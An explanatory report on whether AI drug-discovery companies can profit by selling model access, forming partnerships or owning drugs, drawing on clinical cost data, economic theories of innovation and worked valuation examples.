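# Can a company that only sells AI models succeed in drug discovery, and why did so many become drug makers?

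## How drugs are developed and how an AI company can be paid

Drug discovery is the search for molecules that can treat a disease. Since the early 2010s, investors have put billions of dollars into companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models for this search. Some models predict how a given molecule will behave in the body, and others propose new molecules.

A company with a good model can sell drug companies access to it, design molecules for them in return for staged payments, or develop its own drugs. Many companies that began by selling access or designing for others, including Reverie Labs, became drug makers. The possible reasons make sense only once you know how a drug reaches the market, because costs and failures are spread very unevenly across the stages of development.

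### One drug from target to approval

Work on a pill for, say, a chronic inflammatory disease begins with a target, a molecule in the body (usually a protein) that plays some part in the disease and that a drug might block or boost. Researchers pick the target based on genetic or biochemical evidence, then check whether changing its activity helps. *Incorporating targeted protein structure in deep learning methods for molecule generation* (2025) describes these steps and the chemistry that follows.

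Next, the chemists need a hit, a molecule that binds to the target and affects it. Hits are rare. *An efficient computational chemistry approach to generating negative data for drug discovery* (2026) cites a screen of 284,220 compounds against an opioid receptor in which 51, or about one in 5,600, were active.

Chemists alter a hit over many rounds, making and testing each version, until one binds tightly to its target but not to other proteins and has acceptable ADMET properties (absorption, distribution, metabolism, excretion and toxicity). For the imaginary pill, these cover whether the drug gets from the gut into the blood, where it goes from there, how the body breaks it down and clears it, and whether it does damage. A molecule that binds its target well is still useless as a pill if the liver destroys it within minutes. According to *DrugGym* (2024), a paper on simulating discovery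 programmes, half of all programmes never produce a candidate fit for preclinical development. Reaching one can take more than four and a half years and $13.5 million on average.

The company next tests dosing and toxicity in animals, and then needs permission from the US regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), to test the drug in people. Phase 1 trials enrol about 51 people each and mainly check safety and dose. Phase 2 trials, with about 235 people each, are the first serious test of whether the drug helps patients. Phase 3 trials test this again in about 630 people each, and a company typically runs two or three of them before it applies for approval. Many companies run further trials after approval, known as Phase 4.

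Those patient numbers come from *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024), which estimated the cost of each stage largely from trial contracts that companies negotiated between 2000 and 2018. Its odds of success are somewhat dated. *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) gives newer ones from 10,954 development programmes between 2014 and 2023.

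| Stage | Average length | Cost per candidate (2018 dollars) | Share that passes: Sertkaya and colleagues | Share that passes: Chancellor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before human trials | 31 months | $11.8 million | 68% | no figure |
| Phase 1 | 28 months | $7.1 million | 60.2% | 47.3% |
| Phase 2 | 34 months | $21.0 million | 35.9% | 28.0% |
| Phase 3 | 38 months | $89.3 million | 65.5% | 55.0% |
| FDA review | 16 months | $2.6 million | 88.3% | 91.8% |

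Adding the lengths together overstates the total time, because a company often starts one phase before the previous one ends. Allowing for the overlap, the figures imply about seven years from the first human trial to approval. Clinical development now takes longer, with a median of 10 years in 2025 according to IQVIA (2026), a health data company. The 31 months before human trials are also shorter than the four and a half years in *DrugGym*, probably because the two sources measure from different starting points.

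On Chancellor's figures, only 6.7% of drugs that enter Phase 1 reach the market. The largest companies seem to do better. *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) found an average success rate of 14.3%, with a range from 8% to 23%. Part of the gap arises because Chancellor counts each pairing of a drug with a disease as a separate programme, whereas Schuhmacher and colleagues count whether a drug wins a first approval for any disease.

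Failures roughly triple the cost of developing a drug. If the imaginary pill succeeded at every stage, its developer would spend about $173 million on it, including trials after approval. But only 8.5% of candidates make it from the preclinical stage to market, so a developer needs roughly twelve for each approval. Sertkaya and colleagues therefore divide the cost of each stage by the chance that a drug at that stage will eventually be approved. The $11.8 million of early work becomes about $139 million per approved drug. The same calculation for Phase 3 gives about $154 million, a proportionally smaller increase because most drugs that get that far succeed. With failures included, the total is $516 million. The money is also tied up for years, and charging 11% a year for that raises the total to $879 million.

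Other estimates are much higher. Deloitte's *Navigating the GLP-1 boom* (2026) puts the average at $2.67 billion in 2025 for the 20 drug companies with the largest research budgets. Deloitte starts from everything those companies spend on research and development, while the lower estimate starts from the cost per trial patient and omits other costs, such as developing a manufacturing process.

### Where AI models help and where they do not

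Today's models are mostly used for work before human trials. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, found that the largest share of AI-enabled programmes in small drug companies used AI to design a molecule, typically against a known target, while a smaller share used it to find the target. Another established use is predicting ADMET (how the body absorbs, distributes, metabolises and excretes a compound, and whether it is toxic), which can spare chemists from making molecules that would later fail because of these properties. *AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) cites estimates that AI can cut the time for finding targets and hits by 30–70%.

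The later stages are harder for AI to improve. Phase 1 mainly tests the molecule, so a well-designed one should do well. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* (2026) explains that Phase 2 largely tests the biological idea. If blocking the chosen protein does nothing for the disease, the imaginary pill will fail however well it binds. A better molecule also does little about slow enrolment or the gaps between trials, two of the things IQVIA says slow development.

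*Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* (2026) describes several AI tools that use a trial's design, the drug's target and past results to forecast whether the trial will succeed. A good forecast could save a company the cost of a trial that would fail, but it would not make the drug work.

How much the early work adds to the total cost of a drug is disputed. Santoro (2026), in an opinion article for ProMarket, argues that designing the molecule "was never the expensive part" and that AI has made the cheap end of development cheaper. That is right for a single attempt, but Sertkaya and colleagues estimate that the stage before human trials makes up 40% of the cost of an approved drug once failures and the cost of capital are included. That share is uncertain because nobody publishes reliable preclinical costs for individual candidates. Sertkaya and Berger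 (2024), in *Drug Development*, explain that the ratio of preclinical to clinical spending in the model comes from an earlier study, which relied partly on data that anonymous companies had volunteered.

Even if the 40% is about right, much of it exists because so many candidates fail later. Cheaper design lowers the cost of each attempt, while choosing better targets could reduce how many attempts are needed. Santoro's broader point, that there is more to gain from predicting what will work in patients, still holds after the correction.

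### Three ways to be paid

An AI company can **sell access to its model** to the research department of a drug company, whose scientists run it themselves. The customer pays a subscription or a usage fee, so the AI company earns revenue from the start and for as long as the customer renews. The customer bears the risk that a drug will fail and keeps the profit if it succeeds. Schrödinger has long licensed simulation software to chemists this way, and the newer Chai Discovery has such a deal with the drug company Eli Lilly.

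A pure model company sells access to AI models or software for drug discovery and owns no drugs. *A roadmap for AI disruption in drug discovery* (2026), a post on the industry blog wildtypehuman, says that fee-for-service deals are faster to execute than traditional partnerships and often let the customer use the results however it likes. The post also predicts that prices will fall for all but the most successful sellers as molecule design becomes a commodity.

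In a **discovery partnership**, a drug company names a target and the AI company designs molecules for it. The drug company usually makes an upfront payment, which the AI company keeps whatever happens, and agrees to milestone payments, which are due only if the programme reaches named stages such as the start of Phase 2 or a certain level of sales. It may also pay a royalty, which is a percentage of the drug's sales. Press releases tend to give the headline value, which is the sum of all the payments the contract could produce.

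Very little of that sum is certain. The law firm Goodwin (2026) found that early-stage life science deals in 2025 had a median headline value of $470 million, with 3.7% of the value upfront, which would be about $17 million on a deal of that size. Development milestones made up 33%, and the other 64% depended on sales of a drug that had not yet been developed. J.P. Morgan put the upfront share at 7% in 2025 for biopharma licensing deals at all stages. The share can be even smaller in AI deals. Dubach (2026) counts $82.5 million upfront in the partnerships of Isomorphic Labs, Google DeepMind's drug discovery spin-off, out of a headline value of more than $4 billion.

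Outsiders can rarely see how much of the rest is paid. The closest large count covers acquisitions of drug companies, where buyers often agree to similar payments. According to Fierce Biotech's *Average biopharma biobucks decline, while upfront deal payments rise*, 609 such milestones had come due by mid-2025. Sellers had been paid for 22% of them and had missed 73%. This is only a rough guide because acquired drugs differ from early partnership programmes. An older analysis by a venture investor, LifeSciVC's *Hitting The Milestones* (2016), reported high payment rates for early-stage milestones.

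Partnerships split the risk. If a drug fails, the drug company loses the money it spent on trials, and the AI company loses the milestone payments and royalties, which may have been most of what it hoped to earn. The AI company also has little say in whether development continues, since its partner can drop a sound molecule for commercial reasons. Chancellor lists poor market potential among the leading causes of discontinued programmes.

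**Owning drugs.** The AI company can instead keep the molecules and build a pipeline, its own set of drug candidates. It pays for the early trials with investors' money and may have no income for years. The buyer is usually a larger drug company, which licenses or acquires a single candidate, known as an asset, and takes it through the last trials and to market. Demand for such assets is strong. Deloitte found that 61% of the late-stage drugs at the 20 companies it follows came from outside those companies.

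The price of a drug candidate rises steeply as the evidence improves, especially after clinical proof of concept, the first convincing sign in patients that a drug works. Large drug companies paid an average of $185 million upfront for Phase 3 candidates in 2025, according to BioSpace's *Early-Stage Biotechs Feel the Squeeze as Funding Favors Derisked Assets*. The average was $53 million a year earlier, so it can change a lot from year to year, and it covers only drugs that reached Phase 3. The owner bears the whole risk of failure until it sells the drug.

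Companies often combine these approaches. The consultancy L.E.K. reviewed the most prominent AI companies and found that most began by serving clients while developing a few drugs of their own. The services brought in money, and the drugs helped convince sceptical customers that the technology worked. L.E.K. expected companies to specialise as they matured, partly because few investors want a service business and a risky drug developer in the same company.

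### What would count as success

Whether a company that only sells AI models can succeed depends on what success means. By the most modest definition, it succeeds if revenue from customers covers the cost of its staff, computing and laboratory work. A small software firm with a few dozen loyal customers could do that.

Repaying venture investors is much harder. A venture fund backs many young companies, expects most of them to disappoint, and relies on one or two to make up for the rest. Suppose a fund puts $20 million into each of ten companies and hopes to double its $200 million. Five return nothing, three return the original stake, and one returns three times the stake. That makes $120 million, so the tenth has to return $280 million, or 14 times the investment. If the fund owns a fifth of that company, the company must sell for $1.4 billion. These numbers are invented but not extravagant.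 Such returns are still rare. According to LifeSciVC, a return of more than five times the money is enough to put a deal in the top tenth of venture investments in any sector. A company that earns a steady $5 million a year may therefore please its founders but still fall far short of the return its fund needs.

Drugs suit this kind of investing because their value is just as unevenly distributed. In Deloitte's data, about 9% of late-stage programmes account for around 70% of risk-adjusted expected peak sales, while more than half each have forecast peak sales below $250 million.

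The remaining test is whether the company earns a share of the value of the drugs it helps to create. It might collect the same licence fee whether its model contributed to a medicine that sells for billions of dollars a year or to a programme that failed in Phase 1. Such a company could cover its costs, and might even repay its investors if it had enough customers, but it would still fail this test.

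An AI company has to choose which risk to take. Selling access to its models brings in money early and requires no clinical trials, but a fixed fee doesn't grow when a customer's drug succeeds, and rivals may push the fee down. Owning drugs lets the company claim the full value of a success, but it must fund years of trials that most candidates will fail and that its models may do little to improve. A partnership gives it some of the upside without paying for trials, but most of the payment depends on events years away and on the partner's decisions.

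## What economic theory predicts about who profits from a discovery tool

Since at least the 1960s, economists have studied the choice between selling an invention and using it yourself. Several well-known arguments imply that a company selling only a discovery tool will keep little of the value it creates. A competing line of theory explains when such companies do well. Almost none of this work concerns AI, so applying it to a model that designs drugs takes judgement, mainly about how easy the model is to copy and who else could build one.

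### When an invention is easy to copy

In *Profiting from technological innovation* (1986), the economist David Teece asked why inventors often earn little from their inventions while customers and imitators do well. He argued that when an invention is easy to copy, the profit may go to the owners of complementary assets, the other things a company needs to make money from it, such as factories, service teams and sales forces. Once several firms can make the same thing, competition drives down its price, and whoever controls something still scarce can charge for it.

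*Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, Teece's revised version of the paper, uses the CAT scanner as its main example. The British company EMI invented the scanner and introduced it in the United States in 1973. Hospitals needed more training and servicing than EMI could provide. General Electric and another competitor, Technicare, copied the scanner's main features and already had experienced sales and service staff. EMI lost its lead within six years and had left the business by the eighth year. So owning the final product doesn't guarantee the profit either, if the owner lacks the means to sell and support it.

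Only some complementary assets give their owner this power. Teece calls an asset generic if it needs no tailoring to the invention, like most of the equipment for making running shoes. An inventor can usually rent generic assets on fair terms. Specialised assets are harder to rent because one side has to commit money that it would lose if the relationship broke down.

Drug development needs both trial capacity and experience. Basic trial capacity is fairly generic, because contract research organisations will run a trial for anyone who pays, but experience is harder to buy. *Productivity in pharmaceutical–biotechnology R&D* (Danzon, Nicholson and Pereira, 2005) found that a company's past experience made little difference to its success in Phase 1 but a large difference in later trials, although the benefit levelled off as experience grew. An AI company could therefore probably take its own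 drug through Phase 1 at little disadvantage, and would gain most from an experienced partner after that.

A molecule is also much easier to protect legally than a model. According to Teece, patents give considerable protection to new chemical products but work much less well for most other inventions. His example of a technology that is almost impossible to protect is the simplex algorithm, a mathematical method for finding the best use of limited resources. An AI model that outsiders can rebuild from a published description is almost as hard to protect, and open copies of some leading models already exist. By Teece's argument, profit should therefore move away from the model and towards the patented molecule and the companies that can test and sell it.

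Even a patent does not fully protect a molecule from imitation. Merck patented the antibiotic streptomycin in 1948, but in that period a rival could sometimes get around a drug patent with a small chemical change. In response, drug companies stopped licensing drugs to one another and built sales forces to visit doctors. According to Teece, they became integrated businesses partly because patents alone did not secure their profits.

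Teece allows that some companies can survive on research alone. Universal Oil Products developed refining processes and licensed them to the petroleum industry, where patents on processes were fairly easy to enforce. Customers of petrochemical licensors also often depended on them for a catalyst that could not be reproduced by analysing it, and a licensor could cut off the supply if a customer broke the contract. An AI company that keeps its model on its own servers can likewise cut off a customer's access. Keeping the model there stops customers from copying it, but doesn't stop a rival from training one that is just as good.

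*Patent Protection, Complementary Assets, and Firms' Incentives for Technology Licensing* tested part of this reasoning with a 1994 survey of industrial research in the United States. More effective patents made firms more likely to license their technology, but only if they lacked the specialised assets to commercialise it themselves. Most AI companies lack those assets. If the pattern holds for them, we would expect them to license what they can patent, usually molecules.

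### Selling something the buyer has not seen

*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, a 1962 paper by the economist Kenneth Arrow, describes a problem with selling any kind of information: "its value for the purchaser is not known until he has the information", and by then he need not pay for it.

Suppose an AI company has designed a molecule that it expects to block a disease protein. A drug company can't check this without seeing the structure. Once it has, its own chemists could make the molecule, and without a patent or a contract it would owe nothing. Patents and confidentiality agreements make it possible to sell such a design, but Arrow doubted that legal protection could ever be complete, because using information reveals some of it. For example, a published drug structure gives rival chemists a head start on related molecules. Employees who change jobs also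 take knowledge with them.

The problem is less severe for a model than for a molecule. A drug company can try the model on targets for which it already has unpublished results and see how often its predictions are right, without learning how the model works. But good results on old targets don't guarantee good results on new ones, and new molecules take months to make and test.

Arrow suggested that buyers who remain unsure what information is worth may base their price on the average value of similar information in the past. An excellent model would then sell for the price of an ordinary one until it had a track record. Its maker could earn more by using the model privately and selling the molecules, because laboratory and patient data can show how good they are. This gives companies with the best models a reason to become drug makers, even if nobody can copy their models.

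But Arrow also points out that the original owner of information may not be able to use it as well as others could. This is likely to be true of a small software company with a promising molecule and no experience of trials. A start-up with two drug candidates also cannot insure itself against failure as a large company in effect does, by running many projects that are each small compared with its income.

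A discovery partnership resembles what Arrow calls coinsurance, in which the insurer covers only part of a loss so the insured person still has a reason to be careful. The upfront payment protects the AI company from some of the risk, and the milestone payments give it a stake in the result. Arrow regarded such arrangements as a compromise that sacrifices some protection and some incentive.

### Sell to drug companies or compete with them

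Joshua Gans and Scott Stern combined these ideas in a 2003 paper on how start-ups should commercialise technology. They distinguish four situations, based on whether the start-up can stop an established company that knows about the invention from copying it, and whether that company's complementary assets add much to the invention's value.

| | Established companies' assets add little | Established companies' assets add a lot |
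|---|---|---|
| **Start-up can prevent copying** | It can choose to compete or to sell | It should sell, and can bargain from strength |
| **Start-up cannot prevent copying** | It should compete, quickly and quietly | It should sell, but only to companies known for fair dealing |

Drug discovery belongs mostly in the right-hand column because late trials and sales forces matter so much, so an AI company should normally sell to drug companies instead of trying to replace them. Its row depends on what it sells: a patented molecule belongs in the top row, and a model that others can reproduce belongs in the bottom row, where the seller relies on buyers wanting to protect their reputations.

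In Gans and Stern's framework, an AI company that develops a drug through Phase 2 and then licenses it is still selling to established companies, but its product is a drug candidate instead of a model. The framework gives much weaker support to an AI company that plans to run the largest trials and market the drug itself.

### Hidden quality in drug licensing

Selling molecules is also difficult, because the seller may know about faults that the buyer can't see. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970 using second-hand cars. If buyers can't tell a good car from a bad one, a "lemon", they will pay only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars then keep them, which lowers the average quality of the cars for sale and the price buyers will offer.

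An AI company could likewise keep its best molecules and offer the rest to partners. If drug companies expected this, they would pay less for every molecule, and the AI company would have even more reason to keep the good ones. If hidden quality is a real problem in this market, it would help explain why AI companies moved into owning drugs.

Gary Pisano reported in 1997 that, among 260 biotechnology projects, those developed with partners were more likely to fail than those the originating company kept. Danzon and colleagues found the opposite in a larger and newer set of 1,910 compounds, which more than 900 firms developed in the United States between 1988 and 2000. Drugs in alliances were more likely to succeed in Phases 2 and 3, particularly when the licensee was a large company. Large companies also had higher success rates with compounds they licensed from others than with their own.

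This result doesn't rule out hidden faults, because experienced partners may improve a drug's chances by enough to outweigh any tendency to license out weaker molecules. The study also takes the existence of each alliance as given, so it can't fully separate the effect of a partner from the partner's choice of drug. The combined effect was favourable, though, and that is what matters to a company deciding whether to license a molecule.

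Neuberger, Oraiopoulos and Drakeman (2017) tried to compare licensed and in-house drugs more fairly in *Lemons, or Squeezed for Resources?*. They criticised Pisano for counting a drug once for every disease it was tested against, as Danzon and colleagues had also done. Neuberger and colleagues counted each drug once and compared drugs at the same stage, using the records of 170 biotech companies from 1980 to 2012.

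| Stage | Licensed drugs that reached the market | In-house drugs that reached the market |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 23% of 48 | 21% of 634 |
| Phase 2 | 29% of 52 | 30% of 439 |

The rates are almost the same, but 23% of 48 is only 11 drugs. A sample that small could easily miss a difference of several percentage points. The study also left out deals with older pharmaceutical companies, which are the partners AI companies most often want.

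AI companies usually sell or license their molecules before human trials, so the closest evidence comes from *A breath of fresh air* (2009). It found that compounds licensed at the preclinical stage were as likely to succeed as those the licensor kept. Neuberger and colleagues note that this study also counted each disease separately.

They also suggest why hidden quality causes so little trouble. Buyers repeat critical experiments, read laboratory notebooks and examine individual patient records before they sign. Regulators require detailed data from every trial, which buyers can inspect. So few molecules succeed that, before human trials, the seller has little idea which ones will. A seller may also sell its best drug because it is running out of money. In 1995 the biotech company Idec sold Genentech a majority commercial interest in Rituxan, later one of the industry's most successful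 drugs, in a deal that cost Genentech less than $60 million.

On balance, the evidence suggests that buyers' difficulty in judging the quality of molecules is not a major reason for AI companies to keep them. We can conclude much less from it about the models. No regulator requires a model's developer to produce a standard record of tests, and a drug company may reasonably wonder why anyone with a far better model would sell access to it.

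### Who controls a partnered drug

A partnership contract also assigns control rights, such as who chooses the molecule to develop, who owns the patents and who can end the programme. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole argued in theoretical work published in 1994 that the rights to an invention should go to the party whose effort adds most to its value. But a research company with no money can't compensate its partner for giving up those rights, so the partner may end up with them even when this makes success less likely.

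Josh Lerner and Robert Merges tested Aghion and Tirole's theory in 1998 on 200 biotechnology alliance contracts. Research companies with more money kept more of the control rights, as the theory predicts. The project's stage at signing had a less clear effect.

Giving up control may also affect a drug's chances of approval. Danzon and colleagues describe work by Lerner and Tsai (2000), who found that alliances signed when investors were reluctant to fund biotech gave most of the rights to the larger partner. Those alliances were less likely to produce an approved drug. Poor incentives could explain this, or the projects available in those years could have been weaker.

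In an early-stage deal, the originating company typically receives a royalty of only about 10% of sales. This weakens its incentive to keep improving a molecule, because it would pay for another year of its scientists' work but receive only a small part of the extra income.

This theory predicts that a young AI company that needs cash will sign partnerships on poor terms. If it later raises enough money, it should keep more rights in new deals or develop some drugs alone. A company that sells only model access avoids disputes over these rights.

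### Why specialist suppliers can thrive

In 1998, Timothy Bresnahan and Alfonso Gambardella offered a more hopeful theory for tool companies, arguing that the number of separate buyers matters more than the total size of the market. A general tool is expensive to develop but cheap to supply to one more customer. If many modest-sized companies need it, each will prefer to buy it from a specialist. If a few very large companies account for all the demand, each can afford to develop a version that fits its own work better.

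Ashish Arora, Andrea Fosfuri and Alfonso Gambardella developed this view in their 2001 book *Markets for Technology*, drawing heavily on the example of engineering firms that designed chemical plants for many manufacturers. They also noted that a specialist has less to lose from selling technology because it has no product of its own to protect, whereas a manufacturer that licenses its process strengthens its competitors. A company that only sells models has the same advantage over an AI company with its own drug pipeline, whose customers may worry that they are helping a rival.

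An invented example shows how the outcome can depend on the number of buyers. Suppose that a general drug design model costs $60 million a year to build and update, plus $1 million a year for each customer. With N customers, the supplier must charge each at least $(60/N + 1) million a year to break even. The model is worth $3 million a year to a customer for each drug programme that uses it. A drug company could instead adapt an open model to its own needs for $15 million a year, which is cheaper than building a general model because the result has to suit only one company. Assume that the adapted model would work equally well.

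| Drug companies | Programmes at each | Yearly benefit to each | Supplier's break-even price | Cost of an in-house version | Likely choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 | $6 million | $3 million | $15 million | Buy |
| 10 | 6 | $18 million | $7 million | $15 million | Buy |
| 3 | 20 | $60 million | $21 million | $15 million | Build |

Each row has 60 programmes and a total benefit of $180 million. With 30 customers, the supplier could charge each one $5 million and earn $60 million a year in profit. With three customers, it has no workable price, because each customer would rather spend $15 million on its own version than pay the $21 million the supplier needs.

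The in-house option limits the price even when there are many buyers. If adapting an open model cost $4 million instead of $15 million, the supplier with 30 customers could charge each no more than $4 million, and its profit would halve to $30 million. If adapting the model cost less than $3 million, the supplier could not cover its costs.

Competition could hurt a supplier even more. Suppose two suppliers with equally good models share the 30 customers. Each needs $5 million per customer to break even, which is still less than the $6 million benefit. But supporting an additional customer costs only $1 million, so each supplier is tempted to undercut the other, and the price can fall too low for either to recover the cost of its model. A supplier therefore needs not only many customers but also a model that rivals can't match quickly, which was also Teece's condition.

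Real drug development has features of both the top and bottom rows. Danzon and colleagues' data contain about two compounds per firm, and thousands of small biotech companies now could not build a leading model, though many of them have little money to spend. The largest drug companies have far more programmes and could afford their own models. Suppliers of DNA sequencing equipment are a more encouraging precedent, since they sold to a very wide range of laboratories.

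### Observations that would favour each side

Theory can't establish how quickly rivals catch up with a leading model, how many drug companies will pay for one, or what a good in-house version costs. It also can't show whether better models produce drugs that do better in patients, which affects the value of both selling models and owning drugs. Even if model companies generally moved into owning drugs, that would not prove that selling models fails, because investors might have pushed them to do so for other reasons.

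Some observations would support the case for selling models:

- Suppliers win many customers, including small biotech companies, and most of them renew without large discounts.
- Large drug companies keep paying for outside models after they have tried open copies or built their own.
- The suppliers whose models do best in laboratory tests can charge clearly more than the others.

Others would support the case for owning drugs:

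- Prices for model access fall soon after a comparable model appears.
- A few large customers provide most of a supplier's revenue and later move the work in-house.
- AI companies that have enough money to choose freely, and customers willing to buy their models, still decide to keep their molecules.

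## What the arithmetic of drug value says about selling models or owning drugs

Theory suggests when selling a model or owning drugs should pay better, but not how much money is at stake. Suppose an AI model helps design a drug candidate that would have peak sales of $1 billion a year if it reached the market. The model's developer could charge a software fee for the design work, sign a discovery partnership, or keep the candidate and sell it after clinical proof of concept. The example below combines published averages with invented figures, so it is more useful for seeing which assumptions matter than for predicting profits.

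### How a candidate gains value

The owner's income depends on what a buyer will pay after Phase 2. In *Uneven Frontiers* (2026), Ben Liu estimates what a drug with $1 billion in peak sales is worth at each stage of development. Liu runs Formation Bio, which licenses drugs that others discovered, tests them in patients and sells them on. The company gains if investors accept his view that trials matter more than discovery. So does the venture firm a16z, which published the essay and backs the company, according to its *Investing in Formation Bio*.

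Liu values the drug at $1 billion after a successful Phase 2 trial and works backwards using average success rates and a discount rate of 13% a year, which means that $113 next year is worth $100 today. The largest proportional increase comes between the Phase 1 and Phase 2 results, when the drug's value quadruples from about $250 million to $1 billion. Most of that increase reflects the 30% success rate in Phase 2. A 30% chance of $1 billion would be worth $300 million if the result were due tomorrow, and discounting for an 18-month wait would reduce that to $250 million.

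Phase 2 usually takes longer than that, and the owner pays for it. The table below therefore allows two years for the preclinical stage, two for Phase 1 and three for Phase 2, and uses cost estimates from Sertkaya and colleagues. The preclinical and Phase 1 success rates come from a 2010 model by Paul and colleagues, built on data from 13 large drug companies and Eli Lilly's own records. *Time and Success Rate of Pharmaceutical R&D* (Kimmitt and Vieira, 2020) lists the model's rates.

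| Point reached | Chance of passing the next stage | Cost of the next stage | Value of the candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate chosen | 69% | $11.8 million | $27 million |
| Ready for human trials | 54% | $7.1 million | $72 million |
| Passed Phase 1 | 30% | $21.0 million | $187 million |
| Passed Phase 2 | | | $1,000 million |

Each value is the next one down, multiplied by the chance of reaching that point and discounted for the time it takes, minus the cost of the stage. For example, the value after Phase 1, in millions, is 0.30 × 1,000 ÷ 1.13³ − 21 = 187.

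Liu's $1 billion looks reasonable for a drug of this size. Suppose sales climb to $1 billion a year over five years, stay there for another five and then collapse when the patent expires. Suppose also that 70% of sales is profit. Paul and colleagues give a 70% chance of passing Phase 3 and a 91% chance of approval after that. With these assumptions, the drug is worth about $960 million to a buyer who still has to pay for Phase 3. A seller shouldn't expect all of that in cash. The average upfront payment for Phase 3 candidates in 2025 was less than a fifth of that, although the average includes drugs with smaller markets and leaves out later payments.

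The jump in value at Phase 2 also gives a drug's owner, on average, only the return that investors required at the start. Ten drugs that have passed Phase 1 are together worth $1.87 billion in the table, and testing them costs another $210 million. Three years later, three have succeeded and are together worth $3 billion, while the other seven are worth nothing. The owner has earned the required 13% a year. To earn more, a company needs drugs that succeed more often than average, or cheaper trials.

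### One candidate, three ways to be paid

The calculation assumes a design cost of $13.5 million, the average in *DrugGym*. For simplicity, it treats design costs and software fees as if they all fell on the day the candidate is chosen, and discounts later amounts to that day at 13%. It leaves out the cost of building the model, which the company bears in all three cases.

If the company sells access, the customer's chemists do the design work and the customer pays for the laboratory. In this invented example, the customer pays $1 million a year for three years, and half of that covers support and computing.

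The partnership follows the median early-stage deal in Goodwin's *2025 Year in Review* (2026), which has a headline value of $470 million. The AI company pays for the design work and receives $17 million upfront. It can also earn $155 million in development milestones, which the example splits into $5 million when the drug enters Phase 1, $10 million at Phase 2, $30 million at Phase 3 and $110 million at approval. The example assumes that a successful drug also triggers $150 million of the sales milestones, about half the total, and pays an 8% royalty. That royalty is below the medians of 9.3% to 13% for drugs licensed from Phase 1 onwards, reported in JD Supra's *2025 Year in Review*, a copy of Goodwin's figures, because a company that licenses out a drug earlier should expect less.

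The owner pays for everything up to the Phase 2 result and then sells for $1 billion.

| | Sell access | Discovery partnership | Own until proof of concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected income before discounting | $3 million | $92 million | $112 million |
| Expected cost before discounting | $1.5 million | $13.5 million | $38 million |
| When the money arrives | During the design work | $17 million at signing, the rest over about 20 years | All in year 7 |
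| Expected profit after discounting | $1.5 million | $19 million | $14 million |
| Chance of losing money | Close to zero | Close to zero | 89% |
| Profit if everything succeeds, before discounting | $1.5 million | About $950 million | About $950 million |

The upfront payment is 3.6% of the partnership's headline value but about half of what the contract is worth. The $110 million due at approval adds only $2 million to the contract's value, because approval is 11 years away and has a 7% chance. At the example's odds, the AI company can expect to collect about 12% of the development milestones. That is lower than the 19% of milestone money paid on time in acquisitions of drug companies, according to BioSpace's *Just 9.5% of Life Sciences M&A Milestones Have Been Paid Since 2008*, but acquired drugs have often progressed further.

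The partnership's lead over owning is too small to mean much on its own, but the difference in risk is large. An owner loses $25 million if the candidate fails before human trials and $53 million if it fails in Phase 2. Even a company with ten such candidates has a 31% chance that none reaches proof of concept.

The software fee is much smaller than the other two. But an owned candidate uses up $38 million of investors' money on average, while a licensed programme covers its own costs and the same model can serve many customers at once. Nine paying programmes would match the expected profit from one owned candidate, and 13 would match that from one partnership. A company that could afford to develop ten candidates of its own would need about 90 paying programmes to expect the same profit from fees.

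### Which assumptions change the ranking

The ranking is fragile. Each row of this table changes one assumption and shows the expected profit in millions of dollars after discounting.

| Change | Sell access | Partnership | Own | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 19 | 14 | Partnership |
| Partner pays $5 million upfront instead of $17 million | 1.5 | 7 | 14 | Own |
| Phase 2 success rate is 40% | 1.5 | 23 | 29 | Own |
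| Buyer pays $500 million after Phase 2 | 1.5 | 19 | −10 | Partnership |
| Investors require 20% a year | 1.5 | 13 | −1 | Partnership |
| 20 programmes pay for access | 30 | 19 | 14 | Sell access |

A low upfront payment is quite plausible, since some early-stage deals cover several drugs, which makes the sum per drug smaller. But the owner's expected profit of $14 million is probably too high. Sertkaya and colleagues' costs are in 2018 dollars, and raising them by a quarter for inflation would cut that profit by $5 million. The design budget also leaves out failed programmes. In Paul and colleagues' model, 51% of discovery programmes yield a candidate, so each success has to cover the cost of roughly one failure. That would raise the design cost to about $26 million and reduce the owner's expected profit to almost nothing.

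The 40% row is the best argument for owning drugs. At that success rate, a newly chosen candidate is worth $43 million instead of $27 million. If buyers believed the AI company could achieve that rate, they would pay the higher price and the company could sell straight away. If they don't, the company can capture the extra $16 million only by paying for the trials itself. This is Arrow's problem of selling something whose quality the buyer can't yet see. So owning drugs makes the most sense for a company that has a better model than buyers believe and enough money to wait seven years for proof. A company that wrongly thinks its model is better would make the same choice and lose money.

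### What faster, cheaper and better discovery are worth

The same example shows what different improvements to discovery would be worth to the owner of a candidate.

The consultancy BCG and the charity Wellcome estimated that AI could save 25–50% of the time and cost of discovery, Inside Precision Medicine reported. Halving the design cost, the optimistic end of that range, would save about $7 million.

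Reaching the candidate one year sooner would be worth about $3 million, because a $27 million asset would arrive a year earlier. Fiona Marshall, head of biomedical research at Novartis, suggested that AI could eventually cut five years from discovery but couldn't replace human safety trials (Fortune, 2026). Saving five years would be worth about $12 million. Speed matters more if a rival is close behind, or if the patent term has already started and each year saved adds a year of protected sales. But that extra year comes two decades later, so it adds only about $4 million.

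Raising the Phase 2 success rate from 30% to 40% would add $16 million in value, which is more than the combined gain from halving the design cost and saving a year. But a model that only designs molecules may do little to raise that rate.

Success rates matter because each failure wastes all the work before it. Raising the Phase 2 success rate from Paul and colleagues' original 34% to 50% would reduce the number of preclinical candidates needed for each approved drug from about 12 to about 8. The drug development centre Tufts CSDD (2014) attributed 30.8% of the cost of an approved drug to work before human trials, so even making discovery and animal testing free would leave about 69% of the cost.

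Bender and Cortés-Ciriano (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, reached the same conclusion by comparing improvements at each stage. They found that better clinical success rates would have the largest effect, and that choosing the right compound matters more than speed or cost. They argued that AI research had concentrated on how to make a given compound and neglected which one to make.

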